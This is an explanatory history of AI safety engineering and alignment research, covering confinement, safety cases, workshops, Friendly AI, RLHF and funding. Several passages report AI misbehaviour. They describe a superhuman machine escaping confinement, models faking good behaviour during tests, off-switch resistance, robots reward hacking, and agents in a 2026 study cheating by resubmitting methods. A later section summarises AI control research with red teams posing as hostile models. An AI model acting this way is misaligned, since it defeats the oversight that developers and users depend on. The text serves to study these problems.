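Yampolskiy and Fox's most practical suggestion was confinement, which means running an AI on isolated hardware and restricting what it can communicate. One restriction is to ask it only "safe questions". Suppose a scientist has devised two possible cures for cancer that seem equally promising, and each would take three years to test. The AI may only recommend which to try first. A bad answer wastes three years, but it cannot introduce a dangerous cure, because the scientist devised both. The answer also needs only one bit per option, which leaves little room for a hidden message. Yampolskiy and Fox admit that confinement is a stopgap and that a superhuman machine might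 talk its way out.

They set a long-term "grand challenge" of building a safety mechanism that would still work after an AI had redesigned itself thousands of times without human help. Because a constraint could not do this, for the reasons above, the machine would have to have the right goals from the start. Ideally, each version could also prove that it and its next upgrade were safe.

They also wanted review boards, like those for medical experiments, that could supervise, defund or ban research on general AI, and they called for specialised journals and conferences. Their plan for the field did not identify a donor or an employer.

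### What the argument gained and lost

Dropping moral reasoning let engineers agree that a machine must not crush anyone without agreeing on why crushing people is wrong. It also let them ignore questions about consciousness and blame, which had taken up much of machine ethicists' time, and concentrate on how a system fails.

However, this approach works best for machines with narrow jobs. For a superhuman machine, Yampolskiy and Fox call for a goal system that takes account of all human values, since maximising a single value such as happiness could end in disaster. Designing such a system is at least as hard as getting a computer to weigh W. D. Ross's duties against each other. They had moved the ethical problem from how the machine deliberates to what its designers specify, and it became the central problem of value alignment.

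Löb's theorem, a known result in logic, was an obstacle to the demand for proof. The theorem applies to any consistent formal system T that can do ordinary arithmetic. If T proves the statement "if T proves P, then P is true", then T also proves P. So T cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, because it would then prove every statement, including false ones.

An AI that reasons in T might have to approve a successor that also reasons in T and acts only on proofs of safety. To approve it in advance, the AI would have to infer "this action is safe" from "my successor will have proved this action safe", and the theorem blocks that inference. The AI could check every proof itself, but then there would be little point in building a more capable successor. It could instead give the successor a weaker system whose soundness T can prove, but each generation would need a weaker system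 than the last, and eventually none would be left.

Yampolskiy and Fox acknowledge the obstacle but offer no way around it. They add that a single bug, or a short circuit in the finished hardware, could void the guarantee. They also cite sceptics, including DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, who thought that the challenge could not be solved or that no solution could be verified.

Interest in guarantees returned in a more modest form. Scientists at the *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop* in Berkeley set out a family of approaches that aim for quantitative guarantees, arguing that testing a finished system may not be enough.

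The 2013 paper gave newcomers a goal but few methods for reaching it. Despite its title, it does not discuss hazard analysis or safety cases, the tools that safety engineers use every day.

### Hazard analysis and safety cases

The engineers started from products that companies were about to sell. In *Call for Papers* (2018), Rob Alexander of the University of York invited a mailing list of system-safety specialists to the first International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering (WAISE), which he helped organise. According to *WAISE 2018*, a notice on the CPS-VO research portal, the organisers wanted to revisit safety engineering and the law for AI that works near people, such as autonomous cars.

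A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm, such as a vehicle heading for a person without braking. In hazard analysis, engineers list these states, trace their causes and decide what to do about each, preferably before anyone builds the system. They often take each function and apply prompts such as "none", "late" or "more". An emergency braking system might fail to brake, brake too late, or brake hard for a shadow and cause the car behind to hit the vehicle. Engineers then use a fault tree to work backwards from each hazard to the combinations of events that could produce it. Carmakers rate hazards by how badly they could injure someone, how often the vehicle is in a situation where they could cause harm, and whether the people involved could still avoid it. Hazards with worse ratings require stricter development and testing.

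Machine learning makes this harder because it can create hazards without the faults that traditionally cause them, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A neural network can fail to recognise a woman pushing a bicycle while every part works as designed, because its training data contained nobody like her.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British industry has long used them. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended that operators of offshore platforms submit safety cases to a regulator. An operator has to explain why its platform is safe, not just show that it follows a list of rules, and the regulator looks for gaps in the explanation.

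### A small safety case for a pedestrian detector

A driverless shuttle, for example, might carry people around a company campus in daylight at up to 20 km/h. A neural network looks for pedestrians in the camera images, and the shuttle brakes if someone is in its path. The main claim in the safety case has to include these conditions: the shuttle is safe enough for pedestrians on these roads, in daylight, at this speed.

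The engineers begin with the stopping distance. At 20 km/h the shuttle covers about 5.6 metres per second. If the electronics and brakes take half a second to respond, and the shuttle then slows by 4 metres per second every second, it needs

5.6 × 0.5 + 5.6² / (2 × 4) ≈ 6.7 metres.

They decide that the system must detect anyone in the path at 12 metres, which leaves nearly a second to spare.

They also need a number for "safe enough". Suppose people step in front of each shuttle 20 times a year, and the company will accept one miss per shuttle every 500 years. The system may then miss at most one person in 10,000. A fleet of 50 shuttles would still miss someone about once a decade, so an assessor might well reject the target.

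Testing the detector frame by frame can be very misleading, because misses in successive frames are not independent. A detector that misses a man in a dark coat in one frame will probably miss him in the next. If it finds people in 95 percent of video frames and the camera takes ten frames a second, the spare second gives it roughly ten more chances. The probability of missing all ten would be 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion, if the misses were independent, but because they are not, the real probability is higher. The engineers should therefore count whole encounters. If the system gets through n independent encounters without a miss, they can be 95 percent confident that its miss rate per encounter is below about 3/n. To support a rate of one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 encounters without a miss.

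Adding a backup radar could reduce the amount of testing needed. If the camera and the radar each miss at most one person in 100, and they fail independently, both will miss the same person at most once in 10,000 encounters. About 300 encounters without a miss would be enough to test each sensor for the one-in-100 rate. But the engineers would also need evidence that the sensors fail independently, and heavy rain or a person lying on the road might cause both to fail.

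| Claim | Evidence | What could be wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| The team has found the important hazards | Hazard analysis; accident reports from similar vehicles | Nobody thought of children hiding behind parked shuttles |
| Detection at 12 metres leaves time to stop | Braking tests with a full load | Wet leaves lengthen the stopping distance |
| The data represent the people on the campus | Records of age, clothing, posture and wheelchair use | Winter coats and umbrellas are missing |
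| Camera and radar together miss at most 1 person in 10,000 | Tests on new encounters; a study of joint failures | The sensors fail together |
| The shuttle stays within its stated conditions | A light sensor that stops it at dusk; an incident log | Building work changes the route |

Real safety cases are much longer. In 2022 Markus Borg and colleagues published a complete safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system that used machine learning, though they tested the system only in a simulator.

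One objection to safety cases is that the people who write them want to reach a particular conclusion, and a good format cannot correct for a careless assessor. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review found that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

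A safety case also applies to a particular version of a system, so the shuttle's engineers would have to revisit theirs whenever they retrained the network. The safety case for Yampolskiy's machine, which redesigns itself thousands of times, would be out of date almost immediately.

### The workshops

Three workshop series brought people from both groups together. SafeAI met at AAAI's annual conference, AISafety at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), and WAISE at SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety. The paper counts are incomplete, but the sequence of meetings is fairly clear.

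| Year | SafeAI at AAAI | AISafety at IJCAI | WAISE at SAFECOMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | – | – | 1st edition |
| 2019 | 22 papers | ran | ran |
| 2020 | ran | ran | ran |
| 2021 | ran | ran | ran |
| 2022 | ran | ran | ran |
| 2023 | 28 papers from 48 submissions | ran, jointly with another workshop | ran |
| 2024 | not on the programme | 8 papers from 11 submissions | 7th edition |
| 2025 | not on the programme | unclear | 8th edition |
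| 2026 | unclear | not on the programme | 9th edition |

The count for 2019 comes from *SafeAI Workshop* (2019), by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). CSER helped organise the meeting to embed safety in the wider field and give safety researchers somewhere to publish. The best paper, by a team from IBM, was about detecting hidden "backdoors" in neural networks. *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Yu and colleagues, 2019), from the workshop at IJCAI that summer, groups the talks under safe learning, autonomous vehicles, and value alignment with ethics and bias.

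The 2023 workshop in Washington had the greatest mixture of AI safety researchers and people from engineering organisations. *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023) lists Yampolskiy among the reviewers, alongside people from Airbus, BMW, Renault and NASA. Stuart Russell joined a panel on general AI and alignment, and an engineer from Siemens spoke about driverless regional trains.

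After that, SafeAI no longer appears in AAAI's workshop lists. Akinli-Kocak, Bianco and colleagues do not include it among the 2024 workshops. Alon, Annunziata and colleagues do not include it in *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2025 AAAI Conference* either, though they do list a workshop on datasets and evaluators of AI safety. A SafeAI workshop took place in Rio de Janeiro in 2025, at a conference on uncertainty in AI, but it was probably a different event with the same name. According to its *Call for Papers*, it had no formal proceedings, whereas the AAAI workshop had published its papers. In October 2024, the older series' website, *The AAAI's Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, still showed the 2023 call for papers.

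The AISafety workshop shrank, or at least ended up small. Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)*, report 11 submissions that year, when IJCAI met on the Korean island of Jeju. That number is not directly comparable with the 48 at SafeAI, a different workshop on another continent. dblp's bibliography, *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety)*, stops at 2023. Because it omits the 2024 meeting, its lack of a 2025 entry is weak evidence that the workshop did not meet that year. But IJCAI did not list AISafety among its 2026 workshops, which included newer ones on robots, AI agents and trustworthy AI.

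Interest in safety continued. AAAI's main conference included a track on "safe, robust and responsible AI" in 2024, according to its programme, and the 2026 proceedings on dblp contain a track on AI alignment. Researchers who could publish safety papers at the main conference had less need of a workshop. This may explain much of SafeAI's disappearance, though the organisers may also have got tired.

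WAISE lasted longest, probably because of its host conference, SAFECOMP, which began in 1979, long before AI became fashionable, and whose reviewers are familiar with safety cases. KTH (2025), the Stockholm university that hosted that year's meeting, counted 198 participants, including workshop attendees, half of them from industry. SAFECOMP's programme for September 2026 included the ninth WAISE. Similar workshops have lasted at other technical conferences. DSN's *DSML 2026* was the ninth workshop on dependable and secure machine learning, and a series on safe AI at a computer-vision conference reached its seventh edition with CVF's *7th Safe Artificial Intelligence for All Domains* (2025) and continued in 2026. None of these workshops is large, but each has a parent conference that does not depend on it.

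### The attempt to map the field

The organisers of SafeAI and AISafety knew that their participants did not agree on what the field contained. In 2019 they began to draw up a "landscape", an agreed map of AI safety that they hoped would grow into a body of knowledge. *AI Safety Landscape*, by Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, describes the second meeting, held at Bloomberg's offices in February 2020. Participants wanted an interactive guide for researchers, engineers and regulators, but had not settled whether it should be a wiki. They also debated whether general AI belonged on the map. Some of its problems, such as value alignment, have counterparts in present systems, but others might not arise for years, so including them might be of little use to a working engineer or regulator.

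People from more than a dozen organisations offered to help, and the group planned a specification within a couple of months. A year later Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2021), in *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, invited participants to join a consortium for the landscape. The landscape does not seem to have given the workshops a settled agenda, since the questions for AISafety in 2024 still included how to evaluate AI safety and how to characterise a system's risks.

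Bioethicists could train students with a textbook before settling all their disputes. The landscape group, which relied on volunteers, tried to agree on the whole field first, while one of its likely contributors already had the money and staff to write practical guidance.

### York and the product standards

The Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York began in 2018 with about £12 million from the university and the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that supports engineering safety. This was more than the US Navy's grant for moral robots, and it went to a university where safety engineering already had teachers, students and industrial partners. John McDermid, a York professor who has worked on safety-critical software for decades, also helped to organise SafeAI and AISafety.

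In 2021 the York group published a guide to building the safety case for a machine-learning component, with steps from safety requirements through training data to deployment. It uses a pedestrian detector as an example. The foundation and the university followed the programme with a Centre for Assuring Autonomy in 2024, and York also has a publicly funded doctoral centre in the subject. York researchers have since moved on to newer systems, and SafeComp's *DAIES Workshop Tentative Program* for 2026 lists a paper by Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues on whether language models in cars can meet functional safety requirements.

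Standards bodies created demand for this work. As Qing Rao and Jelena Frtunikj noted in a 2018 abstract in SIGSOFT's *SEFAIS '18*, a neural network has to pass a strict safety assessment before it goes into a production car. The main car safety standard, ISO 26262, dealt with malfunctions. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from a system that works as designed but cannot handle the situation, which is how a pedestrian detector often fails. To meet UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, makers of autonomous products need a safety case. ISO/PAS 8800 added guidance on AI in road vehicles in 2024. A 2023 European regulation on machinery requires an outside assessment of certain safety components that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour.

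Safety standards for AI explain why a student of AI safety engineering can find a job at a carmaker, a certification company or a railway supplier. Machine ethics never had a comparable group of employers with a legal reason to hire. The standards are not proof of the workshops' influence, however, because carmakers would have needed them anyway.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Since 2024, people concerned with the most capable AI models have also adopted the safety case. That March, Joshua Clymer and three colleagues sorted the arguments into four kinds. A developer might argue that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it would behave well even if it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. The British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, began working on safety cases the same year and helped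 develop templates. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework includes safety case reviews for models that reach certain danger thresholds. In October 2025, Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low, and had the evaluator METR review the argument.

These safety cases are weaker than the one for the shuttle. The shuttle was restricted to a campus and a speed limit, but a general-purpose model has no comparable restrictions, and some of its users try to make it misbehave. An argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability can't be carried over to a more capable model. Test results are also harder to interpret. A pedestrian detector performs the same whether or not it is being tested, but language models sometimes recognise a test, and a model with bad aims could behave well until the test was over. Yampolskiy and Fox warned in 2013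 that a machine might learn to fake benevolence faster than people learned to check it.

Their idea of confinement continues in research on AI control, which develops monitoring and restrictions for models that may be working against their developers. In 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues sketched a safety case for such a system, in which a team acts as a hostile model and tries to get past the safeguards. Alignment researchers took up Yampolskiy's concern about stable goals. The engineers kept the name "AI safety engineering" for their annual workshop, but they had less need of a new field because their established profession was using hazard analysis and safety cases before anyone applied them to AI.

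## Value alignment: from a philosophical worry to a machine-learning problem

Four years before the machine ethics symposium, the American writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published a near-book-length analysis of how to build a machine whose goals would be good for people. He called such a machine a Friendly AI. Researchers later took up the same question as "value alignment" and then "AI alignment", and found parts of it that a graduate student could run experiments on. By 2022, one answer to the question was part of the training of commercial language models.

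### Friendly AI and the paperclip maximiser

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used the term "Friendly AI" for AI that makes plans in the real world and acts on them in ways that benefit people and do not harm them. The definition covered behaviour but did not specify what in the machine would produce it. Because it included machines far more intelligent than people, Yudkowsky ruled out any design that works only while the machine is ignorant or misinformed. He also thought friendly behaviour often depends on facts. In his example, two political parties on an imaginary planet fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both ultimately want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller would send cars to whichever side is safer.

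In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) revised his account of what a machine should aim for. He proposed that it should carry out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, wherever their wishes would agree. In their history of the subject, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) regard this as a design philosophy rather than a blueprint, and note that it does not settle how much agreement is enough. A newcomer could debate the proposal but had no way to test it.

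Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, made the danger easier to explain. In his best-known example, a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth, including its inhabitants, into a paperclip factory. Setting a limit does not solve the problem, because a machine told to make exactly one million paperclips can never be certain that it has counted correctly and might use the whole planet to keep checking.

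Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a cleverer machine would not automatically have better aims. He also argued that machines with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and protection from being switched off. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised, brought these arguments together. Burden and colleagues point out that the arguments assume a machine that maximises expected utility, which means picking whichever action has the highest average value on some numerical scale. It is not obvious that people behave like that, or that a very intelligent machine would.

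### How the problem got its present name

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading AI textbook, restated the problem for AI researchers in a November 2014 essay for Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers. They had taken a system's goal as given and worked on pursuing it more effectively. Russell objected that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". He cited Bostrom's worry about extinction, but added that household robots and self-driving cars would soon need much of the human value system too. He proposed having machines learn what people value by watching them.

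Russell had the standing that Frickel and Gross expect in a movement's early critics. According to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he drafted an open letter in January 2015 that thousands of people signed. A conference held in Puerto Rico that month led to the field's first large grants. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) treats his later book, *Human Compatible*, as better proof than Bostrom's book that top scientists took the subject seriously, partly because Bostrom was a philosopher.

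Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalls in *When was the term AI alignment coined* that Russell suggested the word "alignment" to the institute in 2014, though Russell has reportedly said that he did not coin it. MIRI's drafts still used "Friendly AI" in late October but used "aligned AI" by 20 November. A commenter quoted in Language Log's *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment* says the old name was dropped because "friendly" had a special meaning that confused people. MIRI left out "value" because it did not want people to think that learning human values was the whole problem.

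MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the institute's research agenda that December. The agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), calls a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Besides specifying such goals, designers would have to build a machine that reliably pursues the goals it has and lets its programmers correct their mistakes.

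That last requirement is hard to meet. Burden and colleagues describe a result about a machine with an off switch. If the machine's goals give being switched off a low value, it will resist. If the value is high, it will try to make people press the switch. If its designers choose a value in between that leaves it indifferent, it has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown unless things turn out very well.

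Soares and Fallenstein wanted theory to come first, as it had in chess, where Claude Shannon in 1950 described the ideal way to search through possible moves. Most of their open questions were about logic and decision theory, so an ordinary machine-learning researcher had to learn a new subject to contribute. Two years later another MIRI agenda, Taylor et al. (2016), described eight research areas in terms of machine learning, and many of these areas already interested people outside the institute.

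Yudkowsky adopted the new name as well. In *AI alignment* (Yudkowsky, 2015), he compares the task to pointing a rocket in the right direction. He thought "control problem" sounded as if the rocket already pointed the wrong way, and he disliked "AI safety" because engineers have no separate theory for building bridges that stay up. According to an answer in the LessWrong discussion *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, the shorter name spread through a newsletter in April 2018, the Alignment Forum that July and Wikipedia in 2020. The answer also mentions a 2002 conference paper on "value alignment" that hardly anyone had cited. Russell himself switched to other phrases, including "provably beneficial AI".

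### Inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function, the rule that sets how much reward the machine gets for each outcome. Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig describes a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. Its best strategy is to keep dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is the best or nearly the best way of getting what the person wants. Many reward functions usually fit. One that gives zero for everything fits any behaviour, so the algorithm needs a further rule for choosing among the functions that fit.

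In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, identified two flaws in inverse reinforcement learning as a route to alignment. First, a robot that watches its owner get coffee in the morning might learn to want coffee for itself, when it should want its owner to have some. They fixed this by giving the robot the permanent goal of maximising the owner's reward. Second, people who are good at a task often teach it badly if they just do it. Someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare beans are.

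Their alternative is a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. In one example, the players make paperclips, each worth θ to the human, and staples, each worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00, so an expert working alone would make two staples. But if she does that, a robot that assumes she is acting this way learns only that θ is below 0.5. If it began by treating all values of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, its average estimate is now 0.25, and it makes 90 staples, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own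 turn but gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. Demonstrations designed to teach left the robot with better estimates than expert demonstrations did, but an algorithm took the human's role. The games were also hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes even a game about cooking a meal together as previously intractable, and reports a method several orders of magnitude faster. Developers did not end up training chatbots this way, but alignment now had definitions, theorems and a benchmark problem that other people could try to solve faster.

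### The five concrete problems

In the same month, June 2016, researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a list of problems that required no new mathematics to understand. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, were concerned with accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. They illustrated each problem with an office cleaning robot:

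- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking:** the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- **Scalable oversight:** the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but people have time to check only a few of its decisions.
- **Safe exploration:** the robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
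- **Distributional shift:** the robot learned to clean in an office and now works in a factory, where the same habits may be dangerous.

The paper goes through possible solutions and how they could fail. A designer might try to prevent side effects by penalising the robot for any difference between the room now and the room at the start. The robot would then try to stop people from changing the room too. A better penalty would compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing isn't always safe, because a robot carrying a heavy box can cause an accident if it suddenly does nothing.

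Amodei and colleagues said that extreme scenarios were unnecessary and could lead to speculative, imprecise discussion. Readers who thought superintelligence was nonsense could still want a robot that does not break vases. The paper cited existing work on robustness and exploration, so researchers in those areas could recognize their own subject, and it proposed experiments for each problem that they could work on. Amodei and colleagues were also open about their longer-term interest, since they expected the problems to matter more as AI became more capable. Advocates of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, by contrast, had dismissed the established scientists closest to them.

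Other researchers soon took up some of this work. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of the problems into small simulated environments. Two standard learning algorithms became good at collecting the reward they could see but failed tests of whether they were doing what the designer wanted. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) called the 2016 paper a landmark.

### Learning from comparisons

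A year after that paper, two of its authors and several colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). It introduced a method for tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but cannot easily demonstrate or define it. People compared two short video clips of a machine's behaviour and chose the better one, and a neural network worked out scores from hundreds or thousands of these comparisons. MedEthEx had also learned a rule from human judgments, but from four cases that its designers had already scored by hand.

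The network, called a reward model, gives each output a score r. The probability that a person prefers output A to output B is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and the probability that A is preferred is about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 also give 0.73, because only the difference matters. A high score therefore does not by itself mean that an output is good. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model from 1952, and chess ratings use a similar idea.

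Training adjusts the network so that it assigns a higher probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the person's choice. In the example, it is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. If people choose B, training therefore moves the two scores closer together and may eventually reverse their order. The machine then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the predicted score as its reward, while people continue to compare new clips.

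With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The method beat ordinary reinforcement learning at the driving game Enduro but never got past the first level of Qbert. People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the system's interactions. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward function.

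One of the failures Christiano and colleagues reported was an example of reward hacking. In one test, a program with access to the true reward stood in for the people and supplied all the comparisons at the start. The machine playing Pong then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback as the machine's behaviour changes.

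### InstructGPT and its successors

GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, had learned to predict the next word of web pages, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help train it for the second task. The contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. They then ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The three stages used roughly 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts, mostly from OpenAI's customers.

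The contractors preferred the resulting 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. They also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger. On tasks where answers should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. InstructGPT showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias, and it did worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tasks until the researchers adjusted the training. Most of the judges had also supplied training data, but contractors who had supplied none preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

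Researchers soon simplified the method. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to other languages, describes three alternatives. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from 2023, keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but needs no separate reward model. It scores an answer by how much more probable the answer is under the new model than under the original. Identity policy optimisation also learns from pairs but does not assume that a reward model underlies people's choices. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation needs only a judgement of whether a single answer is desirable. Developers now also use AI models to judge answers, often against written principles, and run automatic checks on mathematics and code.

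By August 2026 the research had become partly automated. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten failures in small open models, including agreeing with a user's false belief, stating something the model "knows" to be false, seeking power for no good reason, and reward hacking. Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The agents were scored on what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result they closed on each benchmark, and they tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 40 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 percent on another would score √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20 percent, and one that left any benchmark unimproved would score zero.

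The leading methods improved results on a hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Most of the agents' 1,601 methods trained the small model on its own outputs, and 95 percent of those for power seeking used preference optimisation, mainly DPO. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose methods for the same benchmarks. Their ideas covered seven failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on each after an average of 6.4 hours.

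Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. They also caught the agents cheating in 2.4 percent of cases, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. But the experiment would have been impossible in 2014, because alignment had no benchmarks on which an automated researcher could try hundreds of ideas in two days.

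### Did alignment shrink to fit the product?

Critics can fairly say that alignment succeeded by becoming whatever makes a product better. InstructGPT made a language model do what paying customers asked, which a company with no interest in superintelligence would also have wanted. The word's meaning has shifted to match. The essay *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* quotes a researcher who said, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". In a 2021 thesis, the same essayist had called "alignment" the term more specific to existential risk.

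Some founders of the field hoped for this overlap. Yudkowsky wanted good outcomes to be part of the ordinary job of building AI, and Russell's essay for Edge listed commercial incentives among his reasons for optimism. But companies have the most reason to fix failures that customers notice. Soares and Fallenstein worried about a machine that does well in tests but behaves differently in use, and customer complaints would be a poor way to detect that kind of failure.

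Some researchers kept working on the harder parts. In "debate", a method that Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018, one AI system defends an answer and another attacks it, so that a person can judge a question too difficult to answer alone. Researchers test such methods on problems where the AI is more capable than the supervisor but less capable than an expert, who can then check the result. This work continues the scalable oversight problem of 2016, and it is harder to measure. Chen and colleagues left scalable oversight off their list because it is hard to supervise, and they do not claim that their results carry over to it. So the objection describes the most successful part of the field well, but not all of it.

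Another complaint is that preferences are not the same as values. Someone comparing two answers reports which one looks better at that moment, and may pick the more flattering one. Ouyang and colleagues concede that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to broader human values. Russell had warned in 2014 that people are inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed, and that their values vary from place to place.

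Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* presses the last point, arguing that human nature resists reducing many values to one. Russell replied that nobody he knew in alignment believed in a single universal set of values to put into a machine. In his approach, the machine starts out uncertain and learns what different people want. That answers the charge of imposing one morality, but it does not settle what a machine should do when people want incompatible things. Training one chatbot on the pooled choices of 40 contractors settles such conflicts without anyone having argued for the result. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition did try to address them, but it gave researchers nothing they could measure.

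### What counts as AI safety

"AI safety" has no agreed boundary either. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* defines it as work on the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence, but the main problems it lists are the five from the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which explained them using a cleaning robot.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a much wider definition, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. They think many researchers would accept this definition if asked but do not act on it. Some talk as if only catastrophes from future systems counted, and others treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. Either habit can marginalize work on bias, privacy and misinformation, although this work also addresses harms from AI.

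The two philosophers are mainly arguing about which definition people ought to use. They think a field's boundary affects what researchers read, whom they work with and whom governments consult, so a narrow definition could exclude people who know about harms already happening. They want research on social harms and on catastrophic harms to count equally as AI safety, with each project judged on its merits.

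Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition is a sensible guide for a government choosing advisers. It is less useful for identifying a research field, because people can share the aim of reducing harm without sharing methods, venues or students. An engineer who writes a safety case for a shuttle and a theorist who studies off switches would both fit the definition, but might never read each other's papers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini seem to recognise this, since they call for closer integration between researchers on social harms and researchers on catastrophic ones.

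## AI alignment and safety: donors, employers and training

In 2010, someone who wanted to work full-time on AI alignment could apply to one or two small organisations and had almost nowhere to submit papers. By 2026, AI companies, government institutes, universities and dozens of non-profits offered jobs in the field, and the largest donor expected to commit more than $1 billion within the year. Donors and employers usually call the whole field "AI safety" and treat alignment as its technical core, so their figures rarely separate the two.

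### From small donations to Open Philanthropy

Yudkowsky and two others founded what became MIRI in July 2000. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* names the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as key early funders of the field. The field's close early links with transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits, probably did not help its standing in universities. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe".

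In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit less than a year old, held a meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about superintelligence. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research. By July it had divided about $7 million among 37 projects, chosen from nearly 300 applications. Many of the recipients were university computer scientists, who could now work on AI safety without joining MIRI.

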